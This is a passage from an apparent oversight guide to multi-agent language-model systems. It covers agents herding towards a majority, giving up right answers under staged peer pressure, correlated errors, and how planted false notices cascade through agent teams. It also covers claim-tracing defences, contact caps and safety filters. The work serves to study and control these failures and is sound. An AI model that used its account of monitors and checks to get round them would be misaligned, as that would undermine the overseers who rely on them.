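The dividing line is $b = 1$. With a pull of 0.8, a 60% majority attracts only 58% of the agents who choose again, so it shrinks towards an even split. With a pull of 1.2, it attracts 62% and keeps growing until it reaches 83%. Individual agents behave almost identically in the two cases, so an overseer who looked at a few of their decisions would probably not notice the difference.

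Complete agreement within a reasonable time requires a stronger pull, roughly half the natural logarithm of the group size, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the pull also weakened as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that complete agreement becomes practically unattainable above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they found no limit up to 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried.

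Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may not have such a limit. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement with six models. All of them followed a 75% majority at every size. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 responded less to small majorities as the list got longer, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed them consistently. Giving GPT-4o the totals as well as the list kept its response from weakening.

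Itkin concludes that the older models misread long lists. But GPT-4o did well at every size when he asked only which opinion was more common, and De Marzo and colleagues also saw no major difference in plain counting tasks. It seems more likely that GPT-4o can count a long list but doesn't reliably do so when asked which opinion to support. Either way, an overseer shouldn't expect a large group to herd less. A shared summary that shows running totals could even make the agents herd more.

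### Giving up a right answer

An agent may have good reason to follow a majority that knows more than it does. Experimenters need questions with known answers to tell this apart from herding. The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the classic test on people in 1951, using actors who all gave the same wrong answer. Asch's participants went along with the actors in about 32% of the critical trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which repeats his design with language models.

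Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, asked 11 models 3,299 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then again after six staged peers had all given the same answer, which was right in one version and wrong in another.

| Model | Own wrong answers it corrected after right peers | Own right answers it gave up after wrong peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 99% | 95% |
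| Llama 3 8B | 71% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 35% |
| Qwen2 72B | 56% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | 36% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29% | 10% |

Qwen2 7B copied its peers almost regardless of whether they were right, so its agreement was no use as a check on their answers. The larger models corrected their own mistakes roughly two to three times as often as they gave up right answers, which suggests that they weighed the peers' answer against their own. Both columns probably include some answers that would have changed if the experimenters had simply asked again.

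After several rounds in which the peers had been right, the largest model in each of the five families gave up 31% of its right answers on average, compared with 24% when there were no earlier rounds. Telling a model to check its answer again lowered this share from 44% to 23% for Llama 3 70B but raised it from 31% to 45% for Qwen2 72B, which tended to switch to the majority's answer on reflection.

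These models are now old, but *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every frontier model it tested. They readily moved to a wrong answer close to their own but hardly ever to a far-fetched one. Ten peers were often no more persuasive than five. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in to a majority ranged from 8% for a small Qwen model to 90% for a Llama model, so an overseer can't rely on a figure measured on another model.

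### When the agents create the majority themselves

In those tests the experimenter writes the peers' answers, but in a working population the agents' own choices become the majority that later agents see, so a choice that becomes common early by chance can keep spreading.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested how strongly agents follow one another with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly written songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents made these choices without seeing anyone else's. In eight parallel groups of 720, agents also saw how many recommendations each song had so far. In another eight, agents saw these counts and a list sorted by them.

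The independent agents had stable tastes, since two random halves of their group favoured nearly the same songs. Among agents that saw the counts, parallel groups of the same model ended up with different favourites. The choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than the independent agents' opinion of it did, for all 13 models with sorted lists and for 12 with counts alone.

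Hashemi and colleagues compared these results with a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. In 15 of the 16 groups, popularity moved closer to independent taste in the second half of the experiment. Among the agents, it moved closer in some groups and further away in others, and with sorted lists the average change was near zero. The comparison with people is loose because they listened to music while the agents read lyrics, but the comparison between agents that did and did not see the counts is well controlled.

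Models designed to reason before answering were less affected, while the other models deviated 2.4 to 3.2 times as far from independent preferences. With sorted lists, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more predictable than the people had been. But lower susceptibility did not guarantee that a group would correct itself.

### Why a hundred copies are worth about three votes

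Agents can also make the same mistake without any contact, even when they run on different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong, and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer did so on more than 99% of these questions, although there is no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models had more errors in common, so upgrading every agent may make them less useful as checks on each other.

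Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the test. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 of more than 12,000 test questions wrong. On one question they all gave the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 of the 37 did. At least some of this agreement arose because the questions were flawed.

Statisticians have a formula for how much correlated votes are worth. Suppose each of $n$ agents is right with probability $p$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds up the variance of each vote and the covariance of each pair, which gives the variance of the share of right votes:

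$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)r\bigr]$$

With independent votes the bracket would equal 1. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would have the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With a correlation $r$ of 0.3, 100 votes are equivalent to 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent votes. Ten votes are equivalent to 2.7, so the other 90 agents add only about half a vote. The total cannot exceed $1/r$, here 3.33, however many agents vote.

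Real panels can do as badly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge the relationship between pairs of sentences, and found that their votes were worth only two independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimated that five models gave about 1.6 independent evaluations, because the variance in the number of "yes" votes across packages was 3.1 times what it would be if the votes were unrelated. But 1.6 is probably too low. Good models should all vote "yes" on a package that really does use cryptography, so some of the excess variance is useful agreement. The method can't separate this from correlated errors, which are what matter, because it doesn't use the right answers.

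The effective number of votes doesn't fully determine how often the majority is right. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the approximation

$$P(\text{majority right}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{p - 1/2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each of 100 agents is right 70% of the time and the correlation is 0.3, the majority is right about 78% of the time, little better than a single agent. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the same correlation can arise in another way. Suppose that 30% of the time all the agents copy a single vote, and otherwise they vote independently. The majority is then right about 91% of the time, but in the other 9% all 100 agents are wrong together. An overseer who treats unanimity as the safest signal would accept every one of those mistakes.

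### How to measure the pull

The overseer should start with questions from the agents' real work that have known answers. Each agent answers each question several times, alone and in a fresh conversation each time. These answers give the baseline, and comparing which questions the agents get wrong shows how correlated their errors are.

The agents then answer the same questions after seeing answers from staged peers. The overseer should vary the size of the majority, for example 60%, 75% and 100%, and make it right in some trials and wrong but plausible in others. The peers' answers should appear in the form the agents will see in use, whether a list, a running total or a conversation. Following helps the agents if they correct many wrong answers and give up few right ones, but if the two rates are close, they are herding.

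To estimate the pull itself, the overseer needs a choice between two options. An agent may prefer one of them when alone, so the formula needs an extra constant for that preference. If the agent picks option A with probability $P_0$ when alone and $P_m$ when the margin in favour of A is $m$, then

$$b = \frac{1}{2m}\,\ln\frac{P_m\,(1-P_0)}{P_0\,(1-P_m)}$$

Suppose an agent picks A 60% of the time alone, and 88% of the time when 70 out of 100 peers have picked it. The margin is 0.4 and the pull $b$ is about 2, so a small accidental lead would grow until almost everyone agreed. If different margins give very different values of $b$, the curve doesn't fit that agent and the overseer should rely on the raw percentages.

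How strongly an agent follows its peers depends on how many it sees, as well as on the proportion who act. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that decided whether to pass on a post. Agents almost never shared the post when they saw that 2 of their 10 contacts had, but did so far more often when they saw that 20 of 100 had. Tests on a single agent predicted how far posts would spread through a whole network, but only when they used the number of contacts the agent would really have. A measurement made with five staged peers may therefore be wrong for an agent that will see 200.

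If the budget allows, the overseer can also copy the song experiment by giving the same task to one group whose agents can't see each other's answers and to several parallel groups whose agents have full contact within their group. If the parallel groups reach different answers while random halves of the isolated group agree, chance early events are deciding the outcome.

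## Estimating how far one agent's error spreads

A group can herd towards a wrong answer even if none of its members is faulty. Sometimes, though, one agent makes the first mistake, and an overseer wants to know how many others it will mislead. If others accept the mistake, build on it and pass it on, it becomes an error cascade. Swarm engineers have studied a similar problem in robots, called partial failure, in which a faulty robot stays active enough to keep influencing the others.

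### One stuck robot among ten

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield had ten e-pucks, small wheeled research robots, travel as a group towards an infrared beacon. Their method is derived from the radio-linked swarm with the α rule, but these robots find each other by flashing infrared light. Each robot steers away from anything too close. After 2.5 seconds without having to do so, it turns towards the middle of the flashing it detects, which keeps the group together. As in the lamp experiments, lit and shaded robots behave slightly differently, which moves the group forward at about 12 cm a minute. At least five robots must take part for this to work.

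The experimenters then made one or two robots fail and timed how long the rest took to get clear. A robot that fails completely doesn't move or flash, so the others drive around it. If only its motors fail, a robot stops moving but keeps flashing, so its neighbours keep turning towards it and it anchors the group. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Failure | Time for the group to get clear |
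|---|---|
| None (time to cover the same distance) | 328 s |
| One dead robot | 387 s |
| Two dead robots | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors, still flashing | 879 s |
| Two robots with dead motors, still flashing | 1,279 s, and only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon |

The dead robot delayed the group by about a minute, which is within the ordinary variation between runs. The half-working robot delayed it by about nine minutes. Even in the six successful runs with two half-working robots, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with them.

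Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, had expected this after examining the possible faults of the earlier radio-linked swarm one by one. A robot whose radio fails wanders off and becomes a moving obstacle, which hardly affects the rest. A robot whose motors fail while its radio works still counts as a neighbour, so the others are slow to leave it behind. If the swarm only has to stay together, the same robot does no harm, and its radio even helps keep the network connected. The harm a fault does therefore depends on how far the others rely on the faulty member and on what the group is trying to do.

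### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Extra robots look like spare parts, so one might expect a larger swarm to be more reliable. Bjerknes and Winfield checked this with a formula that engineers use for systems with spare parts. If a group of $N$ needs at least $k$ working members, and each works with probability $p$, the group works with probability

$$R = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i}\, p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{N-i}$$

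They assumed a robot's mean time to failure was eight hours, a figure from a two-year record of 13 robots, so $p = e^{-t/8}$ after $t$ hours.

The effect of group size on reliability depends on how many failures the group can tolerate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each member is sound with probability 0.95 and the group tolerates one partial failure. Its reliability is about 0.91 with 10 members but 0.04 with 100, because an average of five members fail in the larger group. If the group instead tolerates failures in a tenth of its members, reliability rises from 0.91 with 10 members to 0.99 with 100, because the share of failures in a large group is usually close to 5%. Adding members improves reliability only if the expected share of failures is below the tolerated share. If each member is sound with probability 0.85, reliability under the same one-tenth tolerance falls from 0.54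 with 10 members to 0.10 with 100.

In the experiments the swarm always got away from one half-working robot out of ten, but often not from two, so Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that a swarm of any size tolerates failures in a tenth of its robots. In their model, reliability still falls with size, because a larger swarm takes longer to get clear of a failed robot. The swarm's width grows with the square root of the number of robots and its speed falls by the same factor, so the time grows in direct proportion to the number, at about 88 seconds per robot. Ten robots need about 15 minutes, during which any one robot has about a 3% chance of failing. Forty need almost an hour, and the chance rises to about 11%. Above about 35 robots, the expected share of failures exceeds the tolerated 10%. Reliability is about 0.9 for 20 robots and 0.5 for 40, and the same formula gives less than 0.01 for 80.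 With a longer mean time to failure of 24 hours, the swarm could grow to 70 robots before reliability fell to 0.9.

These curves extrapolate from ten robots and assume every failure is the worst kind, so the exact sizes are doubtful. It is easier to believe the mechanism, which is that a group breaks down when faults arrive faster than it can recover. Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that large swarms need robots that can detect and deal with failed neighbours.

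### From a stuck robot to a mistaken agent

A language-model agent that crashes is like the dead robot. It sends nothing, so it can delay work but can't mislead other agents. An agent that is wrong but fluent is more like the half-working robot, because it keeps sending well-formed messages and the others keep acting on them.

Robot swarms are an imperfect guide to how errors spread among agents. A healthy robot that gets stuck beside an anchored one has not broken down, but an agent that accepts a false claim may repeat it and become a second source of the error. The reliability formula also assumes that members fail independently, which is more realistic for robots than for copies of one model. A group of 100 copies would probably go wrong less often than the formula predicts, but when it did, most of its members would be wrong at once.

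An overseer of language-model agents therefore needs to know how many others each mistaken agent convinces. The simplest estimate, the spreading number, is the number of contacts multiplied by the chance that a contact accepts the error. If each agent's output goes to 8 others and each accepts a mistake with probability 0.2, one mistaken agent convinces 1.6 others on average. Those convince 2.56 more, and after five steps about 26 agents hold the error. With 4 contacts the spreading number is 0.8, so on average each step adds fewer agents than the last and the total is 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5.

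Even when each agent that accepts an error passes it on to more than one other agent on average, the error can die out by chance. With 8 contacts, there is a 17% chance that nobody accepts the error at the first step, and about a 30% chance that it dies out at some point. An overseer who sees one error die out therefore learns little about whether the next one will spread.

### A fuller model of spread

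Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, allow for agents that drop an error again. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ holds the error in round $t$, $\beta$ the chance that one exposure convinces an agent, and $\delta$ the chance that an agent drops the error in any one round. Then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_j \bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

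where the product covers the agents whose messages agent $i$ reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already held the error and keeps it, and the second is the chance that at least one source newly convinces it. If every agent reads $c$ others and the error is still rare, the share of agents that hold it is multiplied by $1-\delta+c\beta$ each round, so it grows when

$$c\beta > \delta$$

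An agent that holds an error for $1/\delta$ rounds convinces about $c\beta/\delta$ others in total. The figure of 1.6 applies when each agent passes its error on only once.

The average number of contacts can be misleading when the team has a hub. If 100 workers communicate only with a manager, the average agent has about two contacts, and since 2 × 0.2 is less than 1, we would expect errors to die out. But a manager that accepts an error passes it to all 100 workers and convinces about 20. A worker's error has a 0.2 chance of convincing the manager, so on average it spreads to 4 workers in two steps, which is equivalent to doubling at each step. Xie and colleagues replace $c$ with the spectral radius, a number calculated from the whole map of who reads whom. Here it is 10, and 10 × 0.2 = 2, which matches the doubling.

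Their rule fails for a pipeline, in which each agent hands its work to the next and nothing comes back. The spectral radius is then zero, so the rule predicts no growth, yet in their five-agent pipeline the test signal reached 92% of the agents. It makes more sense to multiply the chances that each agent accepts the error from the one before it. With the fitted $\beta$ of 0.92 and a single hand-over at each stage, an error at the start would reach the end about 72% of the time.

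Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta$ and $\delta$ by tracking a meaningless codeword through teams of five agents for five rounds. The model followed the measured spread closely, but it had two adjustable parameters and only four data points to match. The estimates of $\delta$ lay between 0 and 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped the codeword, and they had no reason to because a codeword can't be wrong. Xie and colleagues describe the threshold as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

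### Three weaknesses in working teams

They then studied an error with some meaning, an outdated notice about where to find data, in six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. In each team of three or four agents, the first agent had the notice in its standing instructions. In five frameworks, every agent came to rely on it in every run, and in the sixth, 89% of agents did on average. The error also spread in teams that had an agent to review the others' work.

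The error's starting point made a large difference in the two frameworks where a manager handles all communication. When the error began with the manager, it spread to 100%. When it began with a worker, it spread to 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. If the manager doesn't accept a worker's mistake, the mistake can't reach the other workers.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to undo with time, because later work builds on them. A correction at step 2 came after 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, one at step 4 after 2.9 rounds, and one at step 6 after 3.9. These numbers measure the contaminated work done before the correction, so they were bound to rise as corrections came later. They don't measure whether late corrections fail more often, though that is plausible.

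### Errors that shrink on the way

A later reader can correct a mistake in a text, whereas no neighbour can repair a robot's motor. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, measured how often this happens. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split the answers into single claims, scored each claim for lack of support with the help of reference facts and a language model as judge, and averaged the scores. Their amplification factor is the last agent's score divided by the first agent's:

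$$A = \frac{h_{\text{last}}}{h_{\text{first}}}$$

A value below 1 means errors shrank along the chain. The factor was 0.84 for two agents and 0.64 for three. Of the claims traced from one agent to the next, the second agent corrected 35.2%, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% as wrong as before and made 7.3% worse. Another 11.4% disappeared, so part of the improvement came from leaving claims out. A further 3.8% were correct claims that the second agent spoiled or needlessly removed. In the three-agent chains, factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

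The factor of 0.64 probably overstates how much the agents corrected errors. The final score of the three-agent chains equals Llama 3 70B's average score to six decimal places, so it seems that Llama, which scored best of the three models, always went last. In a separate test of all six possible orders, final scores were 0.26 and 0.27 when Llama went last, and 0.33 and 0.34 when GPT-5.3 did. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first, so reading other agents' answers appears to have improved its score by roughly a fifth.

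In Xie and colleagues' frameworks, by contrast, the outdated notice reached nearly everyone. The kind of error may explain the difference. A model that learned about photosynthesis in training can recognise another agent's mistake about it, but nothing in its training contradicts a notice about where one project keeps its data. Neither team tested this explanation directly. If it is right, errors about a particular project will spread more easily than errors of general knowledge, and agents will correct them only if they can consult the original source.

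### What team structure changes

Correcting an error also requires somebody to check the work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks such as financial analysis and software repair. In the first kind of team, agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, agents debated, and in the third, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. The fourth combined debate with an orchestrator.

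| Structure | Error amplification | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Separate agents | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Debate | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Orchestrator | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Orchestrator and debate | 5.1 | 45.2% |

Kim and colleagues estimate the factor of 17.2 from the text of the agents' runs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean that one error turns into 17. The separate agents exchange no messages, so no error can spread between them.

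*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a bound that shows why 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. If each of $n$ agents does its own part of a task and goes wrong independently with probability $p$, and a single mistake spoils the result, the team fails with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n \le np$$

so it fails at most $n$ times as often as one agent. Kim and colleagues' main comparison used teams of up to four.

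The differences are much smaller when measured by failed tasks. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table give slightly lower ratios, from 0.98 for debate to 1.18 for separate agents. The amplification factor did not significantly predict success on its own once their statistical model included other measures of coordination.

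The ranking of team structures is more useful than the exact numbers. Teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, while agents working separately made 4.6% more. More contact between agents did not always help. Misunderstandings and conflicts over tasks affected 1.8% of cases with only an orchestrator connecting the agents, and 12.4% when the agents could also talk to each other. An orchestrator that checks its workers' results can stop their errors, but its own errors could spread to every worker.

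### Tracing claims to their origin

Xie and colleagues' defence leaves the network as it is and makes agents less likely to accept errors. A program between the agents splits every message into claims and compares each one with a record of confirmed claims. It passes on claims that the record supports. If the record contradicts a claim, the program sends the message back with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. Its handling of the remaining claims depends on the mode. The least strict mode passes them on with a warning, the middle mode looks for outside evidence if they come from a hub, and the strictest mode always looks for outside evidence. The record also keeps each claim's source and the claims that depend on it, so an overseer can trace a mistake back to the agent that introduced it.

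In tests on three frameworks, the protection mode that used the fewest tokens kept a false claim out of the final result in 89% of runs, and the strictest mode did so in 94%. When the agents only reviewed their own messages, the figure was 32%. Each usable result took about 21,000 tokens in the first mode and 58,000 in the strictest, compared with 13,000 for self-review.

Detection alone barely helped. When Xie and colleagues let the program check claims but not block them, 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence. Blocking works by lowering the chance that an agent accepts an error. In the framework with a supervisor, the least resource-intensive mode cut the fitted $\beta$ from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents that ended up with the error fell from 80% to 18%.

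For accidental errors the benefit is probably smaller than these averages suggest, because most of the tests used deliberately disguised false claims. When the claim was plainly worded, as an honest mistake would be, self-review kept about 85% of runs clean and the cheapest tracing mode about 97%. The program also checked claims against a knowledge base the researchers had built, and many real teams have nothing comparable. If a mistake got into the record of confirmed claims, the program would use it to reject correct claims, which would be worse than having no record.

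### Estimating the number for a real team

An overseer can also run the same program on old logs to measure the spreading number from mistakes that occurred naturally. Suppose reviewers find 50 false claims in the logs of a trial run. Other agents read these claims 400 times, and in 80 of those cases the agent went on to rely on the claim. Each claim had 8 readers on average, and each reader had a 0.2 chance of accepting it, so the spreading number is 8 × 0.2 = 1.6. If all the readings were independent, the uncertainty range would be about 1.3 to 1.9. The true range is wider because readers of the same claim tend to react alike.

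Shared files and each repeated exposure to the same claim also count as contacts. The overseer should count errors about the project's own facts separately from errors of general knowledge, since an average of the two could hide a number above 1. It also helps to record how many rounds an agent takes to drop a mistake. Where a few agents have most of the contacts, the average is too low, so the overseer should calculate the spectral radius instead.

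In this example, either a cap of four contacts or a check that cuts acceptance from 0.2 to 0.1 would lower the number to 0.8. As with conventions, the estimate has to be redone for each new model.

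## Limiting who may interact and how often

An overseer who finds that errors spread too easily can use interaction rules to give each agent fewer contacts or make each contact less likely to pass on an error. Robot swarms have long worked under such limits because their radios are weak, but *Active Matter as a framework for living systems-inspired Robophysics* (2025) argues that designers should also set limits deliberately, by adapting what each robot sends, when, to whom and at what rate.

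A designer can shorten a robot's radio range so that it receives messages from fewer neighbours, lengthen the interval between its broadcasts, or fix what its messages contain. A Kilobot's message holds nine bytes and often carries a single choice. A separation rule limits movement by requiring a robot, whatever else it is doing, to slow down or turn away when another comes too close.

These limits make a group easier to predict. If a robot hears four neighbours and each can name one of three sites, it can receive only 3⁴ = 81 combinations of messages, and a researcher can calculate its response to each. Nobody could do that if the neighbours sent paragraphs of text. A separation rule helps even more, because if it works, it prevents collisions wherever the robots decide to go, so nobody has to predict their decisions.

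### Why fifty robots adapted better with a shorter range

Fewer contacts can also improve a group's decisions. In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) had 50 Kilobots agree on the best of several virtual sites in an arena one metre wide, and changed the sites during the run. Overhead cameras tracked the robots, and a computer sent each robot information about any site within 20 cm. The robot's estimate of the site's quality, from 0 to 1, included random error.

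Each robot remembers one site and its own estimate of that site's quality. Twice a second it broadcasts the site's location with a probability equal to the estimate, so supporters of a site rated 0.8 send a third more messages than supporters of one rated 0.6. Every two seconds it takes one of the messages it has received. If the message names a different site, the robot drops its own site, stops broadcasting and goes to measure the other one. Messages never include the sender's estimate, so one robot's bad reading can't spread. Robots also explore at random and may switch if they find a site that seems clearly better.

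Talamali and colleagues tested whether a robot swarm that favoured a site of quality 0.6 would switch when a site of quality 0.8 appeared. They ran six physical experiments and 100 simulations in each condition, and counted a run as a success if average support for the better site exceeded 80% in the last ten minutes. With the normal communication range of 10 cm, which gives a robot about 1.6 neighbours on average, the swarm switched every time. When the overhead system let every robot hear the whole swarm, the swarm no longer switched reliably. In separate simulations with a smaller difference in quality, no fully connected swarm of more than ten robots adapted.

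They explain this by competition between messages. A robot takes in one message at a time, so a lone supporter of the better site rarely gets through to a robot that also hears 48 supporters of the old one. The lone supporter hears those 48 too, and soon abandons its choice. In the simplest version of their model, robots switch directly between the two sites. Let $x$ and $y$ be the shares of robots that favour the new and the old site, $q_x$ and $q_y$ the qualities of the sites, and $c$ the average number of robots in range. (This sets a rate constant in the model to 1.) The rate at which the new site loses supporters to the old one, divided by the rate at which its supporters win others over, is then

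$$\frac{\text{losses}}{\text{gains}} = \frac{q_y}{q_x}\cdot\frac{1+cy}{1+cx}$$

If one robot in 50 favours the new site, the ratio is about 1.9 when $c$ is 1.6, and about 19 when $c$ is 49. Exploring robots also find the new site at a rate that doesn't depend on radio range. These discoveries more than make up for the losses at short range, but not at full range. If each site has half the supporters, the ratio is 0.75 at any range, so the better site gains supporters. A long range is therefore harmful mainly when few robots have the better information.

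In the simulations, swarms adapted fastest with an intermediate communication range and slowly with a very short one. Robots with perfect sensors did best without communicating at all, but robots with noisy sensors could not reach agreement without communicating. The standard mathematical model, which assumes an infinite swarm in which every robot hears every other, wrongly predicts that the swarm will adapt. The robots' simple rules made it possible to find out why this prediction fails, but did not guarantee that the first model would be right.

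### Charging for messages

A designer can also limit how often robots communicate by charging for each message. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023), up to 24 real robots estimated the share of white tiles on a black and white floor, which was 25%. A robot paid tokens to send an estimate. The robots jointly ran a program that rejected estimates too far from the rest and rewarded the senders of those it accepted. The program also paid every robot a basic income, at ever longer intervals, so that all of them could afford to start. A robot that kept sending bad estimates ran out of tokens and could rarely send any more.

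With 9 of the 24 robots always reporting 0%, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. A plain average of all the readings, with neither a price on messages nor a test for outliers, was off by more than 6.5 points when a quarter of the robots were faulty. The outlier test alone would have kept out many wrong estimates, so the experiment doesn't show how much the price contributed.

The swarm took longer to agree when more robots were faulty. In one simulated run, two non-faulty robots that had sent inaccurate estimates early on earned far fewer tokens than the other non-faulty robots. Rewarding agreement also works poorly in a changing environment, because the first robot to notice a change would send an estimate unlike the others and lose its payment. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that a changing environment would need a more sophisticated program, such as one that discards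 old estimates.

Language-model agents that run on the same model often make the same mistake, so a reward for agreement could silence the one agent that is right. A flat quota, under which every agent may send the same number of messages, seems safer because it limits volume regardless of content.

### Letting a fixed rule decide

A separation rule can constrain a language model's choices even if nobody can predict them. In *SwarmGPT* (2024), a person describes a drone show in ordinary language and a language model proposes movements in time with the music. A separate program, the safety filter, then adjusts the proposed paths so that the drones don't collide or attempt anything physically impossible, while preserving the intended choreography. In nine-drone simulations for the earlier *Swarm-GPT* (2023), some proposed paths led to collisions, all of which the filter removed. Real flights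 could involve additional uncertainties, according to the paper.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, describe a general form of safety filter. Let $h$ be a number that is zero or more whenever the system is safe. For two drones, $h$ could be the distance between them minus the smallest distance allowed. The filter chooses the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies, in the simplest case,

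$$\dot{h} \ge -a\,h$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $a$ is a positive constant. If the smallest distance is 1 metre and $a$ is 0.5 per second, drones 5 metres apart may approach each other at up to 2 metres per second. At 2 metres the limit is 0.5, and at 1 metre they may not get any closer. If the language model proposes 3 metres per second at a distance of 5 metres, the filter reduces the speed to 2. This works however bad the proposal is, provided that the drones measure distance accurately and can brake hard enough.

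Du and Chan recommend that a language model only adjust goals and limits, every few seconds or minutes, while a fast conventional controller with proven stability keeps the machine steady. If the model doesn't respond, the controller keeps its last settings. In their survey, stability guarantees weaken as the model controls the machine more directly, and they are weakest for groups of language models that coordinate in ordinary language. Du and Chan call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem. Overseers can therefore rarely expect proof that a group of language models will stay stable as a whole.

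Their outline of a stability proof assumes that a model's errors are unlikely to exceed a certain size. This assumption makes sense for a target speed, which can be 1 metre per second too high, but the size of the error in a false sentence is much harder to measure.

A filter for language-model agents therefore works best on actions that a program can check. For example, an agent that buys supplies could propose a payment, and an ordinary program could release the money only if the supplier is on an approved list and the amount is within a limit. The program also has to check the group's total spending, because 400 agents that each make an acceptable payment of $1,000 spend $400,000, which may be far more than the budget.

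An ordinary program should make the decision where possible, rather than another language model. In the *LLM2Swarm* project, Strobel and colleagues had a language model write robot programs, then checked each program for syntax errors, correct behaviour in simulation and security weaknesses. They also gave ChatGPT-4o a video of simulated robots wandering at random and asked whether the robots were flocking. It wrongly said they were. This was a single informal trial with a model from 2024, but a fixed rule still has the advantage that an engineer can inspect it line by line.

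### The same limits for language-model agents

Most of the limits on robots have an equivalent for agents:

| Limit on robots | Equivalent for agents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A radio reaches only nearby robots | Each agent can message only the partners on its list | Useful information arrives late or never |
| A robot broadcasts at set intervals | Each agent has a quota of messages | An agent may run out before it reports a problem |
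| A message holds nine bytes | Messages have fixed fields, such as supplier, price, date and source | An agent can't report something that has no field |
| Each robot stores its own choice | Each agent or small team has notes that others can't edit | Agents repeat one another's work |
| Only so many robots fit within range | No agent or file may have more than a set number of readers | Messages between distant agents need more steps |

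Talamali and colleagues' robots tell each other where to look and leave the judgement to the receiver. AI agents could do the same. An agent that finds a cheaper supplier could send the supplier's name and a link to its price list, and the receiving agent would look up the price itself. Limiting messages to fields for a name, a number and a link would also leave little room for instructions. Each check takes time and uses tokens, and checking won't help if the price list itself is wrong.

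Caps on hubs are the hardest limit to apply, because the manager of a team is a hub by design. If no agent may have more than four contacts, a manager can reach 4 agents within one step, 16 within two, 52 within three and 160 within four. A team of 100 workers would need several layers of middle managers, and a message could lose detail or pick up errors at each layer. It may be better to let the manager keep its contacts and have a program check what it sends, since a manager's mistake reaches the most agents.

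### What a cap of four contacts achieves

With four contacts and an acceptance rate of 0.2, the spreading number is 0.8, and an error reaches about 5 agents on average, including the first. About 41% of errors convince nobody. But in a large population, about one error in twenty would reach 20 or more agents, so a cascade of that size doesn't necessarily mean the cap has failed.

The average number of agents an error reaches is sensitive to the acceptance rate, which a review of logs like the one described earlier can only place between about 0.16 and 0.24. With four contacts, that average would be about 3 at the lower rate and 25 at the higher one. With three contacts, it would be only about 2 to 4. An overseer who can't measure the acceptance rate accurately should therefore choose a lower cap than one based on the average.

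A cap on contacts also needs a limit on repeated messages. If an agent sends the same mistake twice to each of its four contacts, and each message has an independent 0.2 chance of convincing the reader, the chance that a contact accepts the mistake rises to 0.36. The spreading number then rises from 0.8 to 1.44, so errors can grow again even though no agent has exceeded the cap.

### What the limits cost

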